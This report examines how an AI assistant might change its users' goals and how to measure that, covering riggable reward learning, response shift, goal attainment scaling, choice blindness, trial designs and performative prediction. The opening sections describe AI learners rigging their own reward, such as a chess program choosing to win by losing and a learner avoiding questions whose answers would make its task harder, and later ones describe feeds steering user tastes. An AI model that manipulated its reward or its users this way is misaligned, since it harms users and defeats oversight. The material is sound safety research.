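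A child who wants the highest score will ask the mother, even if asking her lowers the score by a point whichever career is right, since 9 is still more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning *riggable*, because the learner's actions change which goal it can expect to learn. An assistant that chose when to ask its user for a rating, and what mood to ask them in, could influence what it learns in a similar way.

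Making the expected goal independent of the learner's actions is not enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and the program is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. Whatever it chooses, it has a 50% chance of ending up with each colour's victory as its goal, so the learning is unriggable. But the program will make the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

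What Armstrong and colleagues want is *uninfluenceable* learning, in which the correct reward function depends only on facts about the world that the system can discover but not alter:

*P*(*R* | history) = Σ *P*(*R* | world) × *P*(world | history)

The sum runs over the possible worlds. The system's actions and observations can change its estimate of which world it is in, but they cannot change which reward function is correct in that world.

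They illustrate this with an envelope. A system told to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago has to find out what it says, but a system told to maximise whatever will be written there in an hour can write the reward itself. To fix this, the designers can tell it to maximise the reward that *would have been* written there in an hour if nobody had turned the system on. It can still write in the envelope, but it gains nothing by doing so.

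Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid with the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would say "doctor". The ordinary learner avoided asking either of them and took the money. It valued this at 4.9 points because it still gave banking an even chance, but its score under the correct reward function was −0.1. The repaired learner went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9. An assistant could fail in the same way by never asking questions whose answers would make its task harder.

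The repair has drawbacks, however. Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the system is running. Users need to be able to correct an assistant, but it could try to influence any correction it accepts. The system also needs a good estimate of what people would have wanted without it. Even a perfect estimate would exclude what they had learned with its help, just as an estimate of what a reluctant child would have wanted without a good piano teacher would exclude the love of the piano that the child gained from the lessons.

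Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed a related fix in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. An assistant's action can affect its reward along several causal paths. A video might please someone because it suits their present taste, or it might change their taste so that later videos please them more. With a path-specific objective, designers choose which paths count toward the reward. They could reward the assistant for suiting the user's taste but calculate the reward as if that taste had developed without the assistant, so that it would get no credit for changing the taste.

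But an assistant that gets no credit for a change can still cause it. Carroll and colleagues explain that this approach assumes accidental changes are usually less harmful than changes a system gains from making. Farquhar and colleagues call a setting *stable* if it meets a formal version of this condition, and their simulated recommender suggests that many real settings do not. Derek's assistant would still push him into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition without it. Mara's assistant would gain nothing by lowering what she expects of her friends, but six months of evening conversations might still lower it.

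## Measuring a person's goals before and after an intervention

Mara rated her social life 5 out of 10 in January and 6 in June. That is an improvement only if the scale meant the same thing to her both times. Repeating the question word for word does not guarantee this, because she answers by her own standard, and six months with an assistant may have changed it.

### When the same question changes its meaning

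In 1979, Howard and colleagues reported on an Air Force communication course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course than before it, yet said in interviews that it had done them good. They were probably judging themselves by a stricter standard after the course, presumably because it had taught them to notice their own dogmatism.

Howard and colleagues used the term *response shift* for a change in what a person's self-rating means. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) describes how later researchers divided it into three kinds.

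| Kind | What changes | Medical example | What it could look like for Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | The person's standard for a given score | Someone rates their back pain 5 out of 10. After the agony of a kidney stone, they rate the same back pain 3 | One good dinner a fortnight used to earn a 3 and now earns a 6 |
| Reprioritisation | How much each part counts towards the whole | After a disabling car crash, relationships count for more in someone's quality of life and physical ability for less | Closeness to one friend counts for more, and the number of meetings for less |
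| Reconceptualisation | What the person takes the thing to include | After a depressive illness, someone starts to count exhaustion as part of their mental health | She starts to count evenings with the assistant as social life |

All three spoil the comparison between January and June for a researcher measuring how satisfied Mara is, but they help a researcher studying whether her goals have changed, because they can show that different outcomes would now satisfy her.

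### The then-test

Howard and colleagues proposed a remedy, the *then-test*, which adds one question to the second assessment. For Mara it would go like this:

1. In January, she rates her social life 5.
2. In June, she rates it 6.
3. Straight afterwards, she rates her January social life again, using the standard she has now. She gives it 8.

These three numbers give three differences:

raw change: 6 − 5 = +1

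change by her present standard: 6 − 8 = −2

change in the standard: 8 − 5 = +3

Taken at face value, the result is worrying. Mara now rates her earlier social life 8, though she rated it 5 at the time, so she has become easier to please. Her social life got worse, but her rating rose by a point because her standard fell even more.

The then-test puts both ratings on one standard, but it does not show whether that standard is right. Suppose the shift is 3 points everywhere on the scale. By her January standard, Mara would have rated her June social life a 3. Her social life has got worse by 2 points on either standard, but it is now fairly good by her June standard and poor by her January one. The ratings would be the same whether she was too hard on her friends in January or expects too little of them in June.

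Sometimes there is outside evidence about which standard is better. *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest* compared people's ratings of their own knowledge with an objective measure of how much they had learned. Changes calculated from the retrospective ratings were closer to the objective measure than those calculated from the original ratings. This makes sense, because people who have studied a subject are better placed to see how little they used to know. Mara's ratings can't be checked this way, because no objective measure can show how satisfied she ought to be with her friends.

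A simpler explanation for Mara's 8 is that she misremembers January. If she recalls a birthday party and forgets the empty weekends, her standard may not have moved at all, and the raw change of +1 would be correct. Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021) point out in *Critical examination of current response shift methods* that people also infer the past from the present and a belief about how things usually change. Mara may think that friendships fade as people get older and conclude that hers must have been better in January.

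One way to check is to ask people to recall their first answer. McPhail and Haines did this with 101 older hospital patients, who rated their health from 0 to 100 (*Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, 2010).

| What the patients rated | Average |
|---|---|
| Their health soon after admission | 63.2 |
| Their health at discharge, typically five or six weeks later | 72.5 |
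| Their health at admission, looking back from discharge | 45.7 |
| The answer they believed they had given at admission | 47.5 |

Patients improved by about 9 points according to the raw ratings and about 27 according to the then-test. But they misremembered their original answers by nearly 16 points, which could account for most of the difference. Subtracting this error may overcorrect, though, because patients answered the recall question after the then-test. Some may have repeated the number they had just given, which would make a real change of standard look like bad memory.

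Asking Mara the same question would help. If she believes she answered 8 in January, faulty memory could explain the whole pattern. If she correctly remembers answering 5 and says she was being too harsh, a change of standard is more likely.

According to *Retrospective Pretest*, a paper on evaluating professional training, people looking back usually rate their starting point lower than they did at the time, which makes a programme look more effective. Mara rated hers higher, whereas a wish to see progress would have led her to rate it lower.

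### Testing a whole questionnaire

With longer questionnaires, researchers can look for response shift without relying on memory. They test for *measurement invariance*, which means that the answers relate to the thing being measured in the same way on both occasions. Suppose several hundred people answer ten questions about their social lives before and after using an assistant. A standard model treats each answer as

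*xᵢ* = *τᵢ* + *λᵢη* + *εᵢ*

*xᵢ* is a person's answer to question *i*, and *η* is their underlying satisfaction, which researchers infer from all ten answers. The loading *λᵢ* is how strongly the question reflects that satisfaction. The intercept *τᵢ* is the expected answer when *η* is zero, and *εᵢ* is the part of the answer the model doesn't explain.

Researchers first let these values differ between the two occasions, then force the values to be equal, usually one type at a time, and check whether the model fits the answers clearly worse. If it does, the test has failed, and the type of value that differs suggests what kind of shift took place.

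| What differs between the occasions | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|
| Which questions reflect the underlying quantity at all | Reconceptualisation |
| How strongly they reflect it (*λ*) | Reprioritisation |
| The intercept (*τ*) | Recalibration in the same direction for everyone |
| The spread of the unexplained part (*ε*) | Recalibration that differs between people or parts of the scale |

A failed test means that a change in the raw scores partly reflects a change in how people answer, but it doesn't show why. Sébille and colleagues imagine patients who report less acute pain although their pain in general has hardly changed. They may have got used to acute pain, which would be a response shift, or taken a painkiller that works only on acute pain. Similarly, an assistant that is available at 2am could improve people's answers to "I have someone to talk to at night" more than their other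 answers, without changing anyone's standards.

In *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology*, Carlier, van Eeden and colleagues (2019) applied such tests to 206 Dutch psychiatric outpatients, who answered questions about their symptoms before treatment and an average of 19 weeks later. They found reconceptualisation in questions about mood, reprioritisation in questions about physical and cognitive complaints, and no recalibration. They could not say whether these changes were a bias in the measurement or a benefit of the treatment. A patient who comes to see poor sleep as part of depression has changed what they mean by depression, but may also understand the illness better. The classification into kinds is tentative because the model did not fit the pre-treatment answers well (0.87 on an index where 0.95 is the usual minimum).

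Passing the test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method is valid only if most of the questions have not shifted. Those questions are the baseline for measuring real change. If an assistant lowered all of people's expectations of friends, all ten answers could rise together, and this would appear in the model as a real gain in satisfaction. These tests also need a large group whose members mostly shift in the same direction, so they cannot be run on Mara alone.

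### How often it happens

Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies, of which 130 (86.7%) found at least one response shift. Most studies looked for many shifts, so this figure alone makes response shift seem almost universal. Overall, the studies found only 793 (16.3%) of the 4,868 possible shifts they examined.

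Researchers found recalibration in 39.2% of the cases where they looked for it with a then-test, compared with 16.4% for the most common type of invariance test. Faulty memory may explain part of the gap, since only the then-test relies on people remembering their earlier state.

The typical shift was small. Most median estimates for recalibration were between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, and those for the other two kinds rarely exceeded 0.15. But individual estimates ranged from zero to large, and an average can be near zero because people's standards moved in opposite directions.

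Small shifts still matter when the effects are also small. The experiment on X's feed, for example, moved political opinions by 0.12 standard deviations. A recalibration of 0.2 in one group but not the other could hide an effect of that size or create a false one. Nearly all the studies in the review involved people with a medical condition, so the figures are only a rough guide for users of AI systems.

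### Goal attainment scaling

Satisfaction ratings measure goals indirectly, and there are several alternatives. Each needs to be *reliable*, meaning that it gives similar results when nothing has changed or when different people do the scoring. It also matters whether the intervention could *contaminate* the measure by changing the result without changing the goal.

Kiresuk and Sherman introduced goal attainment scaling in 1968 to evaluate mental health services. The person, usually with a clinician, chooses goals before treatment and describes up to five levels of success for each, from −2 to +2, where 0 is the expected result. The descriptions must be specific enough for an outsider to judge which level the person reached. For Mara's friendships, 0 could be four meetings a fortnight, −1 two or three, and −2 one or none.

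Gaasterland, Jansen-van der Weide and colleagues (2016), in *A systematic review to investigate the measurement properties of goal attainment scaling*, give the formula that combines the goals into one score:

*T* = 50 + 10 Σ*wᵢxᵢ* / √[(1 − *ρ*) Σ*wᵢ*² + *ρ* (Σ*wᵢ*)²]

Here *xᵢ* is the level reached on goal *i*, *wᵢ* is the goal's weight, and *ρ* is the assumed correlation between goals, normally 0.3. A score of 50 means the person did about as well as expected overall.

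Suppose Mara slept slightly better than expected (+1) but got −2 for both her qualification and her friends. The table shows how her score depends on when she sets the weights and levels.

| How Mara is scored | *T* |
|---|---|
| January's levels, with equal weights | 36 |
| January's levels, but in June she gives sleep three times the weight of the others | 47 |
| June's weights, and once a fortnight now counts as the expected level for friends | 53 |

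The same six months can therefore look like a clear failure or a modest success. The method's main advantage here is that a fixed record prevents later changes in standards from affecting the score. An assistant could still bias the record by helping to write the levels and suggesting easy ones. A low score also doesn't show that Mara still wants what she wrote down.

Different raters mostly agree. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly. Gaasterland and colleagues count 0.7 or more as good. Of the eight studies in their review that reported it, seven found values mostly of 0.8 or above. The eighth compared therapists' scores with those of an assessor who did not know which treatment patients had received, and found only 0.478. One study is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to let the provider of an intervention do the scoring.

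None of the 58 articles reviewed by Gaasterland and colleagues tested whether the same rater gives the same score on different occasions. *Improving Self-Management Skills Among People With Spinal Cord Injury* cites an educational study that ran a similar test on five goals, three days apart, and found correlations from 0.749 to 1.000. Gaasterland and colleagues also concluded that the evidence was too poor to establish whether the scores measure what they should.

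### Ranking and trade-offs

Another approach makes people choose between their goals. Sawatzky and colleagues describe one version in which people name the five areas of life that matter most to them and divide 100 points among them. In another, people distribute 12 tokens among the areas that most need improvement. Such tasks can reveal a change of priorities that separate ratings would miss, since someone can rate everything as "very important".

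But because the points must add up to a fixed total, an area can gain points even if the person cares about it no more than before. Suppose that in January Mara gives 40 points to friends, 30 to sleep and 30 to her qualification. If she drops the qualification by June and keeps the other two in proportion, friends will get 57 points. Sébille and colleagues add that people may forget an area they named last time, leave one out because it has improved, or describe one in broader terms.

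Sawatzky and colleagues report that in studies that used tasks of this kind to classify people, 68.2% of participants seemed to have changed their priorities or concepts. This figure measures how often the tasks detected a change, not how reliable the tasks are. Some of the apparent change could be ordinary day-to-day variation, which researchers can estimate only by giving people the task twice before the intervention.

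An intervention can change a person's choices in a trade-off task by temporarily changing their physical or mental state, even if their goals stay the same. Hunger, for example, makes people less willing to wait for a larger food reward. A wellbeing assistant that makes its user calmer or better rested could also affect their choices, so the person should do the task in a similar state each time.

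### Behaviour

A count of meetings with friends doesn't depend on what Mara considers a good social life. Its reliability depends on how complete it is and how long it runs. If she meets friends four times a fortnight on average and the meetings happen independently of one another, there is about a 9% chance that a given fortnight will contain one meeting or none, so one quiet fortnight shows very little. Over 12 weeks she should have about 24 meetings, and the chance of six or fewer is below 1 in 50,000, so a count that low would show that something has changed.

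A change in a person's behaviour may not reflect a change in their goals, because behaviour is what an assistant affects most directly. If the assistant reminds Mara to call her friends, she may call them for as long as the reminders continue without caring about them any more than she did before. If it fills her evenings, she may see them less but still want to see them just as much.

### People who know the user

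A friend or partner can assess the person by standards the assistant has not been adjusting. In the study of traits that brain stimulation patients feared losing, patients and their partners reported similar changes overall. But in another study, relatives noticed an increase in impulsive behaviour that the patients did not notice. Disagreement between a person and an informant may therefore be useful information, not just a sign of unreliable reports.

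*Setting individualised goals for people living with dementia and their family carers*, a review of goal measures, found only one study that had tested reliability. In that study, an independent researcher's ratings of recorded discussions had 95.7% agreement with the original ratings of the same recordings. This high figure does not measure how well a carer knows what the person with dementia wants.

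Informants' reports can also be biased. Informants may use the same assistant, or have their own reasons to like or dislike the change. Mara's friends, for example, might want to see more of her regardless of what she wants. If she withdraws from them, they will know less about her in June than they did in January, so their reports will be less reliable when they matter most.

### AI inference of user states

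An assistant can also estimate how its user feels from their words and voice. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) had three AI models score the same call-centre recordings repeatedly to see whether the scores stayed the same. Only 31 of the 213 measures met their criteria for reliability. Individual scores were often too unstable for a system to adapt to in real time, but some unstable measures were still useful when averaged over many conversations.

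Newer models than those three (GPT-4o audio and two versions of Gemini Flash) may well be more consistent. Some tasks are also easier to rate consistently. Krzemińska and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT rated the personalities of 226 public figures, and its repeated ratings agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. But a famous person's reputation changes much less than a caller's mood, and consistent ratings can still be wrong.

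This measure is probably the easiest for an AI intervention to contaminate. The assistant helps produce the conversation from which it infers the user's state, and users who know that a system is analysing them may change how they talk. An update to the model could also change the scores even if the user hasn't changed. Using a separate model, kept at one version, to score a fixed set of recordings would avoid some of these problems.

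### Defending choices one did not make

When measures of a person's goals conflict, the person's own explanation may not be good evidence, even if it is fluent. Experiments on *choice blindness* show why. In the first experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. They objected in only 13% of these trials. In most of the rest, they accepted the photograph and gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

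Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, show that the usual interpretation, that people have little insight into their own choices, goes too far. They ran two computer versions of the experiment with 64 participants and afterwards asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. Participants correctly identified 135 (65.5%) of the 206 swaps they had not mentioned at the time. Their pupils also widened when a swapped picture appeared, whether or not they said anything, which suggests surprise.

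Most of that evidence comes from colour photographs, where participants later identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. With black-and-white faces, the figure was 29%, and about a third of the pairs people picked out had not been swapped. So some swaps probably went unnoticed, especially when the pictures were hard to remember.

Some participants in the photograph experiment noticed a swap and still defended the picture they were shown. Ten never objected, and eight of them said afterwards that they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. Most of the ten had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment. Others, who objected only some of the time, often thought they had pressed the wrong key.

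In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, the closest parallel to Mara's ratings, researchers altered scores that participants had given, and participants detected 40.5% of the changes. Accepting a false choice may also affect later preferences. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier findings that people came to like the swapped-in option more within seconds. Grassi and colleagues think such changes may occur partly because some people had no strong preference and knowingly changed their minds.

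These were mostly choices about pictures, which matter less to people than their friends do. Still, suppose an assistant wrongly tells Mara, "In January you said you wanted quieter evenings." She might explain why she wanted them, whether she believes the claim, doubts her memory or thinks correcting a machine is pointless. Her explanation would not show that she had said it. It is safer to ask for her current view before showing her the old one, and to tell her that the record could be wrong.

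### A minimum baseline record

All of these methods work better with good information from before the intervention. The record below combines several of them, since their weaknesses differ.

| What to record | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|
| Each goal in the person's own words, why they want it, and whether they approve of wanting it | Telling a dropped means from a dropped end |
| Observable levels of success for each goal, with fixed weights | Scoring progress by the original standard |
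| Ratings with a written description of what a low, middle and high score would mean | Detecting a change of standard |
| A factual account of a typical fortnight | Checking memory when using a then-test |
| A points or ranking task, done twice about a week apart | Knowing how much the answers vary anyway |
| Several weeks of counts for the relevant behaviour | Telling a trend from a quiet fortnight |
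| Separate answers from someone who knows the person well | Finding changes that the person has not noticed |
| Mood, sleep, medication and any current crisis | Judging how far a passing state affected the answers |
| Which changes the person would welcome and which would worry them | Comparing later approval with what they said beforehand |

The written descriptions of scores are worth the effort, since *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest* found that explicit wording on the scale reduced response shift. Choosing and scaling a goal took about ten minutes on average in *Feasibility, reliability and validity of a modified approach to goal attainment scaling*, a study of people in residential treatment for addiction. That study also included control goals, which the treatment did not target. Mara could add one unrelated to her assistant, such as learning to swim. If she lost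 interest in that too, a general loss of motivation would become a more likely explanation.

A baseline can be inaccurate. *Invalidity of True Experiments* warns that distress, drugs and the wish to qualify for treatment can distort what people say about themselves before treatment, and that the treatment may then reduce the distortion. Someone who signs up for a wellbeing assistant during a bad week may describe a worse life and more modest goals than they would two weeks later. Recording the baseline over two or more sessions reduces this risk.

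Mara should complete it before her first conversation with the assistant, because even a setup interview can suggest goals to her. She should keep a dated copy where the assistant cannot edit it and give another to the person who answered questions about her.

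## Separating changes caused by the AI from changes that would have happened anyway

A good baseline record can show that Mara's goals changed between January and June, but not why. She might have dropped the qualification anyway. To judge her assistant's part in the change, we need to estimate her *no-AI course*, which is how her goals would have developed without the assistant.

### How much goals change without AI

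Some of the longest-running evidence comes from students who entered the University of California at Berkeley in 1992. Atherton et al. (2020) asked them to rate the importance of about 25 life goals in seven areas, including career and money, family, religion and helping others. Of the 508 students, 251 answered again at about age 40.

The table shows how closely people's ratings at one age matched their ratings at another. A correlation of 1 would mean everyone kept the same place relative to the others, and 0 would mean the earlier ratings did not help predict the later ones.

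| Period | Average correlation | Least stable area | Most stable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 18 to 22 | 0.63 | Political influence (0.50) | Religion (0.80) |
| Age 22 to 40 | 0.55 | Pleasure (0.44) | Family (0.68) |
| Age 18 to 40 | 0.49 | Career and money (0.36) | Religion (0.63) |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.49 means that about two-thirds of the people who cared more than average about something at 18 still did at 40, compared with the half expected by chance.

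The students also came to rate all seven areas as less important. Correlations cannot detect this, because everyone's ratings can fall without changing how people rank relative to one another. Neuroscience News' *From Teen Dreams to Adult Achievements* reports a similar decline for most life goals among young Icelanders over 12 years. But the decline is slow. The largest decline at Berkeley, for political influence, was 0.40 standard deviations over 22 years, or about 0.01 in six months. If an assistant's users showed an average fall of 0.2 standard deviations in six months, ordinary ageing would be a poor explanation.

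Values, which are broader than life goals, change less than the raw figures suggest. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, surveyed 1,599 Dutch people seven times between 2008 and 2020. The average correlation was 0.53 between consecutive surveys and 0.44 over the full 12 years. The correlation was almost the same for surveys one year apart as for surveys three years apart. Real changes in values should have lowered it more over three years than over one, so most of the shortfall from 1 is probably noise, because people answer slightly differently each time. If values hardly changed within a year, the correlation over 12 years without this noise would be about 0.44 / 0.53, or 0.83.

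Noise affects some measures more than others. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 579,114 people on 358 measures of willingness to take risks. Reliability averaged 0.61 when people described their own attitude to risk, but only 0.25 for tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Two rounds of such a task would correlate at only about 0.25 even if nobody had changed, so a researcher who used one to study an assistant could easily mistake noise for a large change in its users.

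Stability also depends on the person and the value. In the Dutch study, the average correlation over the 12 years was 0.34 for the youngest generation and 0.47 for people born in the post-war years. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, a smaller German study that followed people from about age 28, openness to change became more stable with age, but attachment to tradition and security became less stable.

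People hold on most firmly to what matters most to them. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) asked 2,875 Australians to choose between values twice, two years apart. For wealth, the correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.92 around the 80th percentile of importance but 0.25 around the 20th. Most other values showed the same pattern, though kindness and security did not clearly show it. It is therefore more surprising for someone to give up one of their most important values within months of getting an assistant than to give up a minor one.

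These figures give only a rough idea of what Mara would have done without her assistant. Atherton et al. distinguish life goals, such as a high-status career, from short-term projects, such as doing well in an exam. Mara's qualification falls between the two, and people probably drop courses much faster than life goals. People also tend to sign up for a wellbeing assistant when something in their lives is already changing, so their goals may be less settled than those of a random sample. Many people in these studies would also have used algorithmic feeds by the later surveys, so the figures don't show how goals change without any AI.

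### Why nobody can observe the no-AI course

Let *Y*(1) be the strength of one of Mara's goals in June if she uses the assistant, and *Y*(0) its strength in June if she does not. The effect of the assistant on that goal is

*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)

Mara used the assistant, so we can measure *Y*(1) but not *Y*(0). Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A better questionnaire would not solve it, because *Y*(0) describes something that did not happen. The formal definition of influence has the same problem.

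Neither her goals in January nor her own opinion of what she would have wanted is a reliable substitute for *Y*(0). People can change a good deal in six months without an assistant. Her opinion is a guess, and six months with the assistant may have affected how she makes it.

With a large group, however, researchers can estimate the average of *Y*(0) from people who don't use the assistant, provided they are otherwise similar to the users.

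### A randomised comparison group

Random assignment is the most reliable way to get such a group. For Mara's assistant, a trial could work like this:

1. Researchers recruit people who want the assistant but do not have it yet, and record their goals.
2. They draw lots to decide who gets it now and who has to wait.
3. After six months, they measure everyone's goals again in the same way.
4. They compare the two groups as first assigned, including people who stopped using the assistant.

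The last step matters because the people who continue with an assistant are not a random sample of those who started.

Suppose that 80% of each group want to finish a qualification at the start. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Held the goal at the start | Held it after six months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of the assistant | 80% | 60% | −20 points |
| Comparison group | 80% | 72% | −8 points |

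The assistant's users lost 20 points and the comparison group, which didn't use it, lost 8, so the estimated effect of the assistant is a loss of 12 points. Without the comparison group, the estimate would have been 20.

The size of the trial determines how much to trust this estimate. With 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 18 points. With 50 in each, it runs from about −6 to 30, so the assistant might have had no effect or might have helped people keep the goal.

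The 12 points are also a net figure. Suppose there are 100 users and none took up the goal partway through. Then 20 dropped it, and the assistant caused at least 12 of those losses. It could have caused all 20 if it also helped 8 other people keep a goal they would otherwise have given up. We can't tell from the trial how many of the losses the assistant caused or which users it affected. If Mara is one of the 20 and we know nothing else about her, the chance that she would have kept the goal without the assistant is between 60% and 100%.

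Dropouts can bias trials like this. About half of the Berkeley students did not answer the final survey, and people drop out of AI trials too. If users who stop caring about their goals also stop answering surveys, the assistant will look less harmful than it is. *Long-term Measurements* adds that people may use a chatbot differently when they know researchers are logging their conversations.

### When few people are willing to go without AI

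The comparison group also has to avoid AI, or the trial will only compare one assistant with whatever other AI that group uses. Avoiding AI gets harder as it becomes part of ordinary life.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it studied how much AI tools speed up software developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In a second round that began in August 2025, more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed.

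The raw estimate for newly recruited developers was a 4% speed-up, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR believes the real speed-up was probably larger, because the study was missing the people and tasks that AI helped most.

METR measured productivity rather than goals, but a study of goals could lose its most important participants in the same way. People whose lives an assistant has changed most may be the least willing to give it up for six months. METR is considering higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments. Higher pay might also help a study of goals, but a shorter experiment could miss slow changes in what people want.

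Taking AI away from current users also tests something different from never giving it to them. If the experiment on X's feed had only switched the algorithm off, for example, researchers might have concluded that the feed had no effect on political opinions.

Researchers can do without an AI-free group by comparing versions of a system or topics of conversation. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports a 28-day trial that compared topics. A company can use such a comparison to choose between two designs, but any effect the groups share cancels out, so the comparison does not estimate how users would have changed without the AI. Observational studies can follow many more people in everyday life, but any change they find may be due to something else that happened during the same months.

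### Randomising each prompt

A *micro-randomised trial* randomises moments instead of people. For example, Mara's assistant could decide at random, at seven each evening, whether to suggest that she contact a friend. Researchers would check whether she contacted one within 24 hours. Over six months, this gives about 180 evenings from one person. Because the suggestions are made at random, busy days and bad moods should be about equally common on evenings with and without one.

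The method suits systems that make the same kind of decision many times. No one has to give up the assistant, and developers can see whether a prompt works better at certain times or stops working after a few weeks.

But it may miss slow changes. Suppose that many users take part and the results are as follows, again with invented numbers.

| Month | Contacted a friend after a suggestion | Contacted a friend with no suggestion | Difference |
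|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| June | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

In both months, suggestions made users more likely to contact a friend, so they were a success by the trial's measure. But from the first month to the second, users contacted friends less, both on evenings with a suggestion and on evenings without one. Conversations with the assistant may have gradually lowered everyone's interest in friends, or the decline may have had nothing to do with the assistant. The trial cannot show which, because even the users who got no suggestion on a given evening had already had months of these conversations.

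Researchers could look for slow effects by giving one group suggestions on 70% of evenings and another on 30%, then comparing the two groups' goals after six months. This would measure the long-term effect of more frequent suggestions, but to measure that of the whole assistant, researchers would still need a comparison group without it.

### Switching the system on and off

In a *crossover* design, the same person alternates between periods with and without the system, and so serves as their own comparison. Mara might use her assistant for a month, stop for a month and then repeat both, with the order chosen at random. Researchers usually leave a gap between periods so that the effects of one can wear off before they measure the next.

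This works well for effects that come and go quickly. Coutinho and colleagues could compare their patient's mood on two stimulator settings because it changed soon after clinicians switched between them. (The clinicians chose those settings, not an AI.)

The method fails when a change outlasts its cause. Suppose Mara rates a goal's importance at 8 out of 10, and each month of using the assistant permanently lowers her rating by one point.

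| Month | Assistant | Importance of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | 7 |
| 2 | Off | 7 |
| 3 | On | 6 |
| 4 | Off | 6 |

The average is 6.5 both with and without the assistant, so the crossover shows no effect even though the assistant caused the whole loss. A longer gap between periods would not help, because the goal does not come back. Lasting changes matter most to someone worried about the assistant, so a crossover gives false reassurance in the worst case.

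If many people take part and half of them start without the assistant, researchers can compare the two groups using the first month alone. In this example, the average would be 7 for people who started with the assistant and 8 for the others. That comparison is sound, but it amounts to a one-month trial with a randomised comparison group.

### Withdrawing the system in stages

In staged withdrawal, researchers remove parts of the system one at a time from people who already use it. They might remove the evening conversations first, wait a month and measure the users' goals, then remove the prompts and measure again. Because goals could also change over those months for other reasons, researchers can randomly choose who starts first and use the people still waiting as a comparison group.

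If people who lose the evening conversations regain an interest in their goals and those still waiting to lose them do not, the conversations were probably suppressing that interest. If the interest does not return, the assistant may never have affected the goals, or it may have changed them permanently.

A withdrawal is therefore more informative after a randomised trial. In the earlier example, the assistant reduced the share of people with the goal from 72% to 60%. Suppose the share rises to 66% after a complete withdrawal, while it stays at 72% among people who never had the assistant. Then about half of the effect reversed during the waiting period, and the rest lasted at least that long.

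Withdrawal can also have its own effects. Someone who loses a nightly conversation may feel lonely and call friends more often for a few weeks, which could look like the return of an old goal. Measuring again several months later would help show whether the change was temporary. Some users cannot safely go without a system, as the Dutch patient with the brain stimulator could not, although in his case doctors adjusted the device.

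### Predictions that change what they predict

An assistant cannot reliably test its picture of what its user wants by seeing whether that picture comes true, because a prediction about a person can change what the person does. Researchers call such predictions *performative*. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a feed that predicts someone will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the person more likely to watch it. Traffic forecasts can have the opposite effect. If an app predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and it fills up.

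In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made accurate economic forecasts impossible. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can still come true. If *R*(*p*) is the outcome that follows from announcing the forecast *p*, the forecaster needs a value for which

*p* = *R*(*p*)

At least one such value exists if the outcome is a proportion between 0 and 1 and small changes in the forecast never make the outcome jump.

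Suppose an app tells all the students on a course how likely they are to drop out, and a higher forecast discourages more of them. If the app announces a probability *p*, the share who drop out is *R*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.5*p*. When it announces 40%, 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, so 40% drop out and the forecast is exactly right. If it had announced 0%, only 20% would have dropped out, so half of the students who dropped out would have stayed.

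Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that forecasters can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, however strongly the predictions influence those outcomes. But such predictions may not help distinguish the people who will do something from those who won't. If people become as likely to do something as a forecast says, a forecaster who tells everyone 50% will be right on average, since about half of them will do it, but will have no idea which half. Perdomo points out that someone looking only at the data might conclude that such a forecaster was very good and had no influence.

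Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why a system's accuracy does not show how it was achieved. Let φ be the present system and θ the one about to replace it. The error of the new system after its release is

Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) = Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))]

*D*(φ) describes how people behave under the present system, *D*(θ) describes how they will behave under the new one, and Risk is the average prediction error. The first term on the right is the new system's error in predicting people's present behavior, which engineers can reduce by *learning* more about them. The bracketed part is the change in error that comes from changing people's behavior, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *steering*. A feed's predictions might improve because it models its users' tastes more accurately or because it has narrowed those tastes, and its accuracy score could be the same either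 way.

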